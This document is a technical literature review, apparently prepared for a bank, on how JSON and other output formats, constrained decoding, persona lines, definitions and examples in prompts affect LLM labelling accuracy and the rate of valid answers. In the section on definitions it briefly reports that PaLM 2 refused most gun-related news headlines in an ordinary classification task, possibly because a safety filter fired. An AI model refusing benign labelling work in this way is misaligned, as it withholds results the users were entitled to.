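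The paper concludes that strict formats can help classification, but the stereotype task is an exception. Four of the five models did worse on it when the prompt asked for JSON. Llama-3-8B lost 26 points although only 1.6% of its JSON answers failed to parse, so most of the new errors must have been answers that parsed but were wrong. Its accuracy also varied far more across the nine prompts when they asked for JSON (a standard deviation of 22 points) than when they asked for plain text (3 points), so some wordings probably did much more harm than others.

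The share of answers that failed to parse depended on both the model and the format:

| Answers that failed to parse (%) | Diagnosis | Finance | Sports | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, JSON | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, XML | 32.5 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, YAML | 34.4 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, JSON | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, YAML | 86.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

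GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON answers always parsed on these four tasks, and Gemini's almost always did. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses on reasoning tasks. Their best example is the puzzle about the last letters of names, on which Llama-3-8B fell from 70.1% to 28.0% with JSON, although only 0.15% of its answers failed to parse. But this argument doesn't apply to Claude 3 Haiku's 63-point loss on mathematics, where 60% of its JSON answers failed to parse. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0%, no worse than in plain text.

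### The reply from .txt

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding, and objected that the prompts for JSON mode were much worse than those for plain text. The JSON-mode prompt for the letter puzzle included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the answer before the reason and solved 1.8% of the puzzles, compared with 56.7% in plain text.

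Kurt also showed that measured accuracy depended on the parser. He scored the same recorded Llama-3-8B answers to one version of the letter puzzle with three parsers. Accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku, and 61% with a few hand-written patterns that also accepted forms like "e-S-S-E".

He then reran the reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with a prompt that showed the exact JSON form. On the letter puzzle, accuracy was 73% without a mask and 77% with one. That is a difference of six answers out of 150, too few to show that the mask helped. With the mask, accuracy also rose by one point on school mathematics and by three points on keeping track of objects that people swap. The results do support the narrower claim that the mask did not lower accuracy.

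They are less informative about the effect of asking for JSON. For mathematics and the letter puzzle, Kurt used prompts with JSON examples in both the masked and unmasked runs, so he measured $b - c$ but not $a - b$. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this and gave the unmasked runs a plain-text format instead. Llama-3-8B still scored about the same in both formats, with 80.0% in plain text and 79.5% in enforced JSON on mathematics, and 74% and 78% on the letter puzzle.

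GPT-4o-mini was different. It did about equally well in both formats on mathematics and letters, but not on the swapped objects:

| GPT-4o-mini on swapped objects (%) | Plain text | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 95.1 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| Three worked examples | 92.7 | 62.6 | 65.9 |

Castillo tried to improve the prompts but could not close the gap. His plain-text parser was slightly more lenient, but that is unlikely to explain a 27-point difference. He and Kurt left out classification because they agreed that structured output helps there, so neither checked the results of Tam and colleagues on the four tasks closest to the bank's.

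### Models trained to follow instructions

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and six had been trained further to follow instructions. When the models had to find an answer in a passage and write it out, enforcing JSON lowered the accuracy of all six instruction-tuned models by 2 to 11 points. Two of the five base models improved, one of them from 42.5% to 59.6%, probably because the JSON format stopped them from rambling.

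On an instruction-following test, the instruction-tuned Llama model's score fell from 84.1% to 52.6% with JSON output. This probably exaggerates the damage, because some of the instructions concern punctuation and layout, and JSON can make them impossible to follow.

Schall and de Melo describe classification as relatively stable under constraints. They tested it with two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on general knowledge and one on common misconceptions. The software compared the probabilities of the listed options, either normally or after the opening of a JSON object, rather than having the models write an answer, so the models could not invent a label in either case.

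| Instruction-tuned model | General knowledge, plain → JSON | Misconceptions, plain → JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.4% → 41.0% | 51.8% → 56.1% |
| DeepSeek | 48.3% → 46.7% | 31.9% → 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 37.4% → 33.3% | 16.9% → 32.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% → 59.9% | 49.2% → 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 48.0% → 46.8% | 26.6% → 23.6% |
| Phi-3 | 67.4% → 55.4% | 62.9% → 56.1% |

"Stable" describes only some of these models. All six lost accuracy on general knowledge, and two lost 12 points or more. No answers were invalid in either condition, so the JSON opening must have changed which options the models chose.

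### Separating the request from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues measured the effects of the format request and the mask separately. They gave each model the task alone, the task with a format request, and the task with the same request and a mask. The request included examples and a formal description of the format. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks with right answers were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions with four options, and logic puzzles with two to six options.

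They began by comparing formatted answers with plain ones, with several versions of the format prompt. Six open models, three tasks, four formats and two settings (mask on or off) make 144 combinations. Accuracy differed significantly from plain text in 76 of them, with 72 losses and 4 gains. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results at the threshold they used. The losses were concentrated in certain tasks:

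| Task | Combinations | Significant losses | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 48 | 40 | 1 |
| Logic puzzles | 48 | 26 | 2 |
| Graduate science questions | 48 | 6 | 1 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from asking for a format. With the fullest prompt, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect appeared when the prompt only asked for the format, and in the other three it appeared only with the mask. The mask raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in plain text.

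One likely reason for the lower accuracy is that models write out less working when they have to fit it into a format. The formatted answer was shorter than the plain one in 71% of comparisons, and the median difference across all comparisons was 162 tokens. Models most often turned a right answer into a wrong one when the format changed the answer's length the most, whether it made the answer longer or shorter. Less working would explain why the losses were largest on mathematics. The bank may lose less accuracy, since a customer message needs little working, but Lee and colleagues did not test such a task.

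Accuracy mostly recovered when the model reasoned before formatting its answer. Answering in plain language and converting the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted answer in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in two. Reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before giving the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes a similar method, in which the model writes a free draft and then converts it to the required format. Tam and colleagues had also found that answering first and converting afterwards scored about as well as plain text for most models.

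Among closed models, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on average from the request, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5. Enforcing JSON lowered these three models' scores by no more than 2 points on any task. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a result. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model mainly on JSON.

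### A study with the opposite result

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, separated the same steps on 200 school mathematics problems and concluded the opposite, that enforcement is the step that lowers accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

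Asking for JSON raised accuracy for two models and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 3.4 points. Enforcing the format then lowered Llama's by 25.3 points. In the first run of this experiment, Qwen3-8B scored a strange 27.2% in plain text because it reasoned at length and hit the token limit before answering. Verma turned that reasoning off and reran everything. Such errors can easily create an apparent format effect of 20 points or more where none exists.

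Much of the conflict with *The Format Tax* comes from one Llama model. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b, not far from the average drop of 1.6 points in *The Format Tax*. Lee and colleagues did not include a Llama model among the six they tested.

The two studies also used different tasks. Both tested Qwen3-8B with its extra reasoning switched off. Asking for JSON raised its accuracy by 4.2 points on school mathematics. On competition mathematics, the fullest JSON prompt lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points, and the mask lowered it by a further 5.2. Competition problems need more working, so a model probably loses more accuracy when the format shortens that working. Differences in the wording and content of the two prompts could also have contributed.

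The choice of parser matters most when a study compares enforcing a format with only requesting it. Lee and colleagues used a lenient parser. If validity were unrelated to correctness, accuracy on the same outputs under a strict parser would have been about 32% without the mask ($0.557 \times 57.3\%$) and about 51% with it ($0.922 \times 55.7\%$). The mask would then have appeared to raise accuracy by 19 points instead of lowering it by 1.6.

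*When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a short prompt that asked for JSON, and counted an answer only if it was both right and directly readable as JSON. GPT-4o solved 95.7% of the school mathematics problems and Gemma 2 9B solved 88.4%, but both scored 0% because they put every answer inside code-block marks. A few lines of code to strip the marks would probably have recovered most of these answers.

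They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 52.5% when a mask enforced JSON but the prompt didn't mention it. It scored 84.2% without a mask, using a prompt that another model had rewritten several times to fix its errors. Llama-3.1-8B can therefore solve most of these problems and write the answers in JSON, but a mask alone isn't enough to make it do so. Lee and colleagues didn't include the combination of a mask and a prompt that doesn't mention JSON, because it produced incoherent text.

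That can't be the whole explanation for the 25-point loss, since Verma did ask for JSON in the prompt. At least one condition of Nguyen and colleagues' proof must have failed, perhaps because the mask blocked the spacing or intermediate steps that Llama would have written. A breakdown of the wrong answers would settle the cause, but Verma doesn't give one. The book's advice to run the same model with and without the mask before relying on the mask is still sound.

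### Wrong answers in valid JSON

Enforcing a schema seems riskiest for very small models, which companies use on phones and other devices with little memory. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 artificial problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The schema had one field for the answer and none for reasoning.

| Share of outputs (%) | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
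|---|---|---|
| Valid under the schema | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Right answer, even in broken JSON | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Right answer in valid JSON | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Wrong answer in valid JSON | 49.5 | 88.9 |

A program that needs valid JSON could use about the same number of right answers with or without schema enforcement. Without enforcement, more than a third of the outputs failed the schema check. With enforcement, nearly all of these became wrong answers that passed it. A lenient parser would have raised the share of right answers from the unenforced outputs from 12.0% to 19.7%.

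One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate with enforcement because it was very bad at producing the JSON by itself. Its accuracy also differed between two programs for running the mask, so the software may cause part of the effect. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested separately, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, so the problem persisted at 3 billion parameters.

The largest loss came when Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. All its answers were valid JSON with or without the mask, but the mask lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one, which a calendar program would accept.

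Here too, a condition of the proof must have failed. The mask may have required a field order or spacing that the model didn't naturally use, but Ray did not test this. The result is a reason for caution with this particular combination of model, schema and software, but it doesn't show that masks generally halve accuracy.

Other tests of function calls, in which a model names a function and fills in its inputs, found no such loss. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and Verma found that enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%. The same Llama model had lost 25 points on mathematics, but function calls are short and need no written working.

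### Which of these tasks resemble classification

In a classification task, the model chooses from a fixed list of labels, writes a short answer and usually needs little reasoning. Most of the tasks in this dispute differ in at least one of these ways. Multiple-choice questions have a list of options, but it changes with each question, and graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles can need a long chain of reasoning.

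| Task | List of answers | Long working needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labelling tasks (Tam and colleagues) | Mostly fixed | Usually not | JSON request better than plain text in 13 of 20 comparisons |
| General-knowledge questions (Schall and de Melo) | Four options | Usually not | JSON opening cost instruction-tuned models 1 to 13 points |
| Graduate science (Lee and colleagues) | Four options | Yes | 6 losses and 1 gain in 48 combinations |
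| True-or-false logic (Ray) | Two answers | Some | Mask raised right answers in valid JSON from 27.2% to 33.3% |
| Competition mathematics (Lee and colleagues) | None | Yes | 40 losses and 1 gain in 48 combinations |

The losses are generally smaller on tasks more like classification, though the general-knowledge questions show that a short list of options doesn't guarantee a small loss. In Cook and Song's classification tests, the average loss from asking for JSON was also small, at less than one point. The 25-point and 43-point losses are therefore poor forecasts for the bank.

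Tool selection is a more useful comparison because the model picks a name from a short list or answers "None". In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on this task in English and Korean. Each request came with ten tools, including one correct tool in half the cases and none in the other half. Using the same prompt each time, Lee had the models answer freely in up to 256 tokens, on one line, or on one line with a mask that permitted only the ten names and "None".

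The one-line condition is there because a mask also controls when the answer ends. Comparing free answers directly with masked ones attributes both effects to the mask, which Janghoon Lee says happened with the 1.6-point figure from *The Format Tax*. With the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit lowered the share of correct "None" answers by 20.0 points. The mask then raised it by 19.5, so comparing only free and masked answers would have shown almost no change.

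| Qwen3-0.6B, correct answers (%) | One line | One line with mask |
|---|---|---|
| English, a tool fits | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| English, no tool fits | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| Korean, a tool fits | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| Korean, no tool fits | 44.0 | 63.5 |

When a tool fitted, masked answers were more accurate than free ones for every model in both languages. When none fitted, masked answers were less accurate in four of the six model-language combinations, by up to 29.5 points. So the mask made the models choose a tool more often, including when they should have declined. The mask permitted "None" only as the whole answer, while the scoring also accepted "None" inside a longer reply. A model that would have explained itself before declining had to start with a tool name or "None". The bank could have the same problem if its escape label is a single word that the model wouldn't normally start with.

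### Which valid answer the model chooses

Asking for JSON can also change a model's answers when any answer is acceptable. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", and asked for one word, either in ordinary chat or in JSON. When the prompt was "Pick a word", the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of replies in chat to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

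Parikh used surprisal to measure how unusual each model's answers were across all the prompts. An answer has a surprisal of one bit if half of the other models' replies contain it, and two bits if a quarter do. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 in JSON. XML had a similar effect, YAML and CSV had no reliable effect, and putting the answer in square brackets made the models' answers slightly more varied. Models often write JSON and XML when they call tools, so the effect may come from that part of their training.

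Individually, only six models changed significantly, all towards the common answers. In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer was the same in chat and JSON. Individual models could still switch completely, as when Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a colour every time in JSON but never in chat.

Enforcing a schema added very little to the effect of asking for JSON. On the 36 models that supported enforcement, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 with a request for JSON and 1.53 with an enforced schema. This matches the finding in *The Format Tax* that most of the effect comes from the request, here on a task with no reasoning to shorten and no wrong answers.

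Parikh notes that less variety does no harm in classification, where each text has one correct label. But some customer messages fit two labels about equally well. For example, "My card hasn't come and I think someone took it" could be card_late or card_lost, and a change of format might shift such messages towards whichever label is more typical for the model. This is a guess, because Parikh's prompts had no label list. The bank could check it by classifying the same few thousand messages in plain text and in JSON, then comparing how many go to each queue.

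## Experiments on role instructions and written rules

The bank's template opens with a role instruction, "You are an experienced customer-service agent at a bank," which contains no information about the labels, unlike a written rule such as "If a new card has not arrived, choose card_late, even if the customer thinks someone took it." Researchers have tested both role instructions and written rules by adding them to prompts or removing them while keeping the texts and models the same.

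Most of these experiments measured only accuracy or agreement with human coders. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) also measured how often an answer could count as a single label from the list, but none of its prompts had a role instruction. The evidence on whether roles and rules lead to more correct labels is therefore much better than the evidence on whether a role prevents invented ones.

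### Sixty-four versions of one prompt

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat. They labelled 100 texts per study by hand, then built a prompt from six parts and included or left out each part in every combination, which gives $2^6 = 64$ prompts. Seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters labelled every text with every prompt.

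To estimate what each part contributed, they fitted a regression. For each model, prompt and text, let $a$ be the share of the three human coders whose label matches the model's, so $a$ is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The regression is

$$a = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_6 x_6 + \gamma \log(\text{text length}) + \text{study} + \text{model} + \text{error},$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the prompt includes part $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The study and model terms allow for the fact that some studies are harder and some models better.

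| Part of the prompt | Estimated change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | +0.031 |
| Label wording | +0.016 |
| Role instruction | +0.013 |
| Definition of the topic | about +0.006 |
| Request to reason step by step | about +0.006 |
| Description of the study and its data | about +0.003 |

Each of the six parts appears in half of the 64 prompts, with every combination of the others, so its coefficient is essentially the average agreement of the 32 prompts that include it minus that of the 32 that don't. In 1,000 comparisons between a model's label and a human coder's, the rules add about 31 matches and the role adds about 13. All six parts together add about 75 if their effects add up. The regression assumes that they do, so it can't show whether a role helps more when the prompt has no rules.

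Nakamura and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals but do not print the values. They cluster the standard errors by study, because errors on texts from the same study are likely to be related. That leaves only 14 independent groups, too few to trust a ranking of prompt parts with results as close as those for label wording and the role.

Agreement with human coders is also an imperfect measure of quality. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the human labels were "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would match the coders more than 86% of the time. A prompt part that made models answer "no" more often would raise agreement on these studies without making the models better at recognising the topic. On a question about emotive rhetoric, the three human coders agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so no prompt could match all three well.

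The choice of prompt mattered more for texts on which the human coders disagreed. For each text, the researchers calculated how much the 64 prompts disagreed, on a scale from 0 (all the same label) to 0.5 (an even split). A split of 58 prompts to 6 gives about 0.17. In the seven studies with more reliable human coding, gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.041 on texts where the coders agreed and 0.165 where they did not. Six of the seven models showed this pattern. The exception, Mistral-7B, often changed its labels on both kinds of text.

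### Definitions that match the coders' own

Another experiment found little benefit from a role but a large benefit from a definition. *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Allen, Polat and Groth, 2024) describes a classifier built for a competition on detecting hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims in text written by another model, not invented labels. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 a role to suit each text, such as lexicographer for dictionary definitions, along with a description of the task, a definition of hallucination and labelled examples.

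In one experiment, researchers removed the examples from the prompt first, then the task description, the role and finally the definition, testing the classifier after each removal. Removing the task description and the role hardly changed the results, but removing the definition made them clearly worse. The order may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers removed the definition last, when none of the other three parts remained to make up for its absence.

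In the 64-prompt study, by contrast, the topic definition added almost nothing. Half of those prompts contained classification rules, which probably gave much of the same information. Many of the topics, such as taxes and gun control, also have a clearer everyday meaning than "hallucination".

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show how much can depend on the definition of hallucination. People labelled 900 answers that three small models gave to general questions, marking an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false claim. GPT-5-mini then labelled the same answers using four prompts that combined two definitions with two layouts.

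One definition of hallucination matched the human labellers' rule, and a stricter one counted any claim that the reference answer didn't support. For example, if the question is what colour the sky is and the reference answer is "Blue", the answer "Blue, because of the way air scatters sunlight" is a hallucination only under the stricter definition. The brief layout stated the definition in a few lines, and the structured layout added rules and a five-question decision tree.

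| Answers labelled as the human did | Brief prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsupported claim counts | 69.0% | 63.1% |
| Only contradictions and false claims count | 85.9% | 87.1% |

Correcting the definition raised agreement by 17 points with the brief prompt and 24 with the structured one. Structure made almost no difference with the right definition, but with the wrong one it lowered agreement by about 6 points and raised the number of acceptable answers that GPT-5-mini marked as hallucinations from 266 to 317. The decision tree probably made the model apply the wrong definition more consistently.

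Other models responded very differently when Valjakka and colleagues switched from the brief prompt with the unsupported-claim definition to the structured prompt with the human definition. On 300 answers from Mistral-7B, GPT-5.4's errors fell from 144 to 57, while Claude Opus 4.7's barely changed, from 46 to 44. Llama-3-8B's errors rose from 108 to 119, although it had passed all six simple test cases for the new rule.

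Nakamura and colleagues found a similar limit for small models when they rewrote the rules for a task on which human coders had agreed poorly. The new rules had clearer definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and explained how to handle mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions. The improvement among the human coders may be partly inflated, because they wrote the new rules themselves and then relabelled the same texts.

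More detail has limits for other models too. *Navigating the Prompt Space*, a study of social science texts, reports that a little context about the labels gives the largest gain. Adding more usually helps only slightly and sometimes lowers accuracy. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, four recent models reached 82–88% agreement with human labels when prompted with codebooks written for human coders. In recognising promises in messages, most of the variation in accuracy came from the choice of model.

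### Expert personas on factual questions

Most persona experiments use exam questions instead of labelling tasks. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six models with expert personas of different lengths. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest.

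The personas also hurt some written answers. When asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, although there is only one. This is a single example, but the average score for mathematics answers also fell slightly.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. They did not test this directly, but it fits their finding that models trained more heavily to follow developers' instructions lost more accuracy on MMLU. In two models trained on another model's written reasoning, every persona improved answers on reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field, so for these models the extra text probably mattered more than the expertise.

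*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that personas such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions. Personas of experts in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and those of a layperson, a young child or a toddler often did. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said in *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* (Knowledge at Wharton) that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out. A 2024 study of 162 roles, which Hu and colleagues cite, also found no reliable benefit.

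These results are consistent with the small gain in the 64-prompt study. A model either knows the answer to an exam question or doesn't, while classifying a political text may require judgement about what a category covers. "You are a political scientist" could hint at the category's scope, though a written rule would state it more directly.

There is one hint that a role might reduce invalid answers. Hu and colleagues found that expert personas improved several kinds of open-ended answers, which another model graded out of ten. The largest gain, 0.65 points, was on extracting information from a text, and they attribute it partly to better formatting. But none of these persona experiments counted invented labels. The bank could easily measure the effect by running the same messages with and without the first line of its template and comparing the number of unusable answers.

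### Personas in a team of models

Some systems have several copies of a model discuss a label, each with a different personality. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on transcripts of online mathematics tutoring, with an eight-code codebook. Two copies labelled each passage separately and then discussed any disagreement. If they still disagreed, a third copy decided. The researchers made the two copies assertive, empathetic or neutral, and compared their labels with those of human coders.

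Borchers and colleagues tested teams of model copies with assigned personas, using six open models and more than 77,000 coding decisions. Mixing personalities delayed agreement in four of the models and did not reliably improve accuracy. In most conditions, a single copy did at least as well as the team. The personas described a style of discussion rather than expertise, so the experiment doesn't show how a team of specialists would perform. It also didn't measure invented labels.

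### Definitions in the schema or in the prompt

A bank that uses a JSON schema can put its definitions in the prompt or in a field description in the schema. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested whether the choice matters. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the order of their argument, such as conclusion first and reason second. The four labels were made-up words (tomil, varek, selmo and drava), so a model could not guess what they meant. Halterman and Keith's generic-label test had a similar purpose.

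Lin ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic and repeated each condition five times. Four of the models were run both with and without extra reasoning, and the table shows the results without it. The system prompt is the instruction that a developer sends before the user's message. In the last column, the system prompt contained the right definitions, but the schema paired them with the wrong labels.

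| Accuracy (%) | No definitions | Schema only | System prompt only | Right in prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.8 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 |

Without definitions, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 did better by luck. In a run that Lin examined, it used only two of the four labels, and these were right for many of the messages.

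Definitions in the schema clearly helped every model, so the models use them. Putting them in the system prompt worked noticeably better only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. That evidence is weak, because GPT-4.1's gain of 12.5 points is six of the 48 messages, and repeating each message five times doesn't enlarge the sample. Putting the definitions in the user's message instead lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy to 68.3%.

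In the conflict test, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 7.1%, far below chance, which means it mostly followed the wrong definitions in the schema. GPT-5.5 scored 100% with the definitions in either place but lost about 27 points when they conflicted, so a test with consistent definitions would not have shown how much the schema influenced it.

The bank could create such a conflict by accident if an engineer changes the definition of card_late in the prompt but forgets to update the copy in the schema. The model may then keep following the old version without causing a parsing error. Lin recommends keeping one master copy of the definitions and generating the other copies from it.

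These effects would probably be smaller with ordinary label names. While designing the test, Lin found that models often scored near 100% on familiar categories wherever the definitions were placed, because they could infer what the categories meant. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether definitions in either place prevent invented labels.

### When definitions lower the validity rate

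Atreja and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon-7B on four tasks: toxicity, sentiment, the stance of a reply to a rumour, and the framing of news headlines about guns. They varied whether the prompt included definitions, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score for each label, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether its wording was long or short. Each task had 16 prompts, except sentiment, which had eight because it had no definitions. The experiment produced 362,928 answers in total.

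A program counted an answer as valid if it contained exactly one label from the list. If the prompt asked for scores, they also had to add up to 1. The researchers calculated accuracy from the valid answers only. The last column below is this accuracy multiplied by the share of valid answers, which estimates the share of all texts that received the right label. In each cell, the first figure is without definitions and the second is with them.

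| Model and task | Valid answers (%) | Accuracy of valid answers (%) | Right among all texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, headlines | 89.8 → 98.5 | 53.2 → 67.8 | 48 → 67 |
| PaLM 2, headlines | 40.4 → 0.7 | 62.1 → 76.3 | 25 → 0.6 |
| Falcon-7B, headlines | 65.0 → 37.7 | 37.7 → 38.1 | 25 → 14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rumours | 99.9 → 99.7 | 61.8 → 61.5 | 62 → 61 |
| PaLM 2, rumours | 90.8 → 80.6 | 61.7 → 60.9 | 56 → 49 |
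| Falcon-7B, rumours | 45.9 → 42.7 | 7.4 → 7.3 | 3 → 3 |

Definitions helped GPT-3.5 Turbo on headlines by both measures. PaLM 2's accuracy on headlines appears to rise by 14 points, but that figure covers fewer than 1% of the answers, and the model refused most of the others. It had already refused many headlines without definitions, so the gun-related subject may have triggered a safety filter, and the definitions may have made this more likely.

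The researchers attribute the other losses to longer and more complicated instructions. That is plausible for Falcon-7B, which often didn't follow its instructions and once answered a rumour question with "Mike Pence is a hypocrite." But longer prompts didn't always lower the validity rate. Cutting the wording by about half raised PaLM 2's validity rate on rumours from 74.4% to 97.0%, but lowered it on sentiment from 96.0% to 73.6%.

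Prompting for scores instead of a label usually produced fewer valid answers. Falcon-7B's rate of valid answers on rumours fell from 71.9% to 16.8%, often because the scores did not add up to 1. PaLM 2 was an exception on sentiment, where scores raised its rate from 77.0% to 92.6%. When prompted for a label, it sometimes answered "negative", although the only negative labels on the list were "very negative" and "somewhat negative".

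Atreja and colleagues give examples of invented labels like this one but don't count them separately from refusals, arbitrary text and bad arithmetic. The models are also from 2023, and newer ones rarely give invalid answers, so the bank shouldn't expect losses of this size. It should still check the validity rate after adding definitions, particularly if it uses a small model.

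## Experiments on examples in the prompt

The bank's template includes two example messages, labelled card_lost and transfer_failed. A model could learn four things from them: the answer format, the label names, how common each label is, and the rule that links messages to labels. Researchers isolate the effect of each by corrupting it and leaving the others unchanged.

| What examples can teach | A change to the bank's examples that tests it |
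|---|---|
| Answer format | Keep the messages and delete the labels |
| Label names | Replace card_lost with "Class 2" |
| Share of each label | Show three card_lost messages and one transfer_failed |
| Rule | Keep the messages and the labels, but shuffle which goes with which |

In many of these experiments, the software only compares the probabilities of the listed labels, so the model cannot invent one. Such experiments show how examples affect accuracy, but they cannot measure the validity rate.

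### The answer format

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested twelve models, of which GPT-3 was the largest. The prompts usually contained 16 randomly chosen examples. When the researchers kept the example texts but deleted the labels, the models did about as well as they did with no examples, or worse.

A newer model can do much worse with unlabelled examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) tested Mistral-7B on sorting tweets and search results into illicit promotion, such as drug sales, and harmless text. With 32 labelled examples, the model wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless texts. With 32 unlabelled examples, it flagged 42% and scored lower overall than with no examples. Wu and colleagues think the model could not infer the rule from the texts alone, so it labelled most of them illicit. The bank should therefore avoid pasting unlabelled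 customer messages into its prompt as background.

One labelled example sometimes makes a large difference. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The prompt listed the four labels and asked for the label only. The table shows F1 by number of examples.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
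|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

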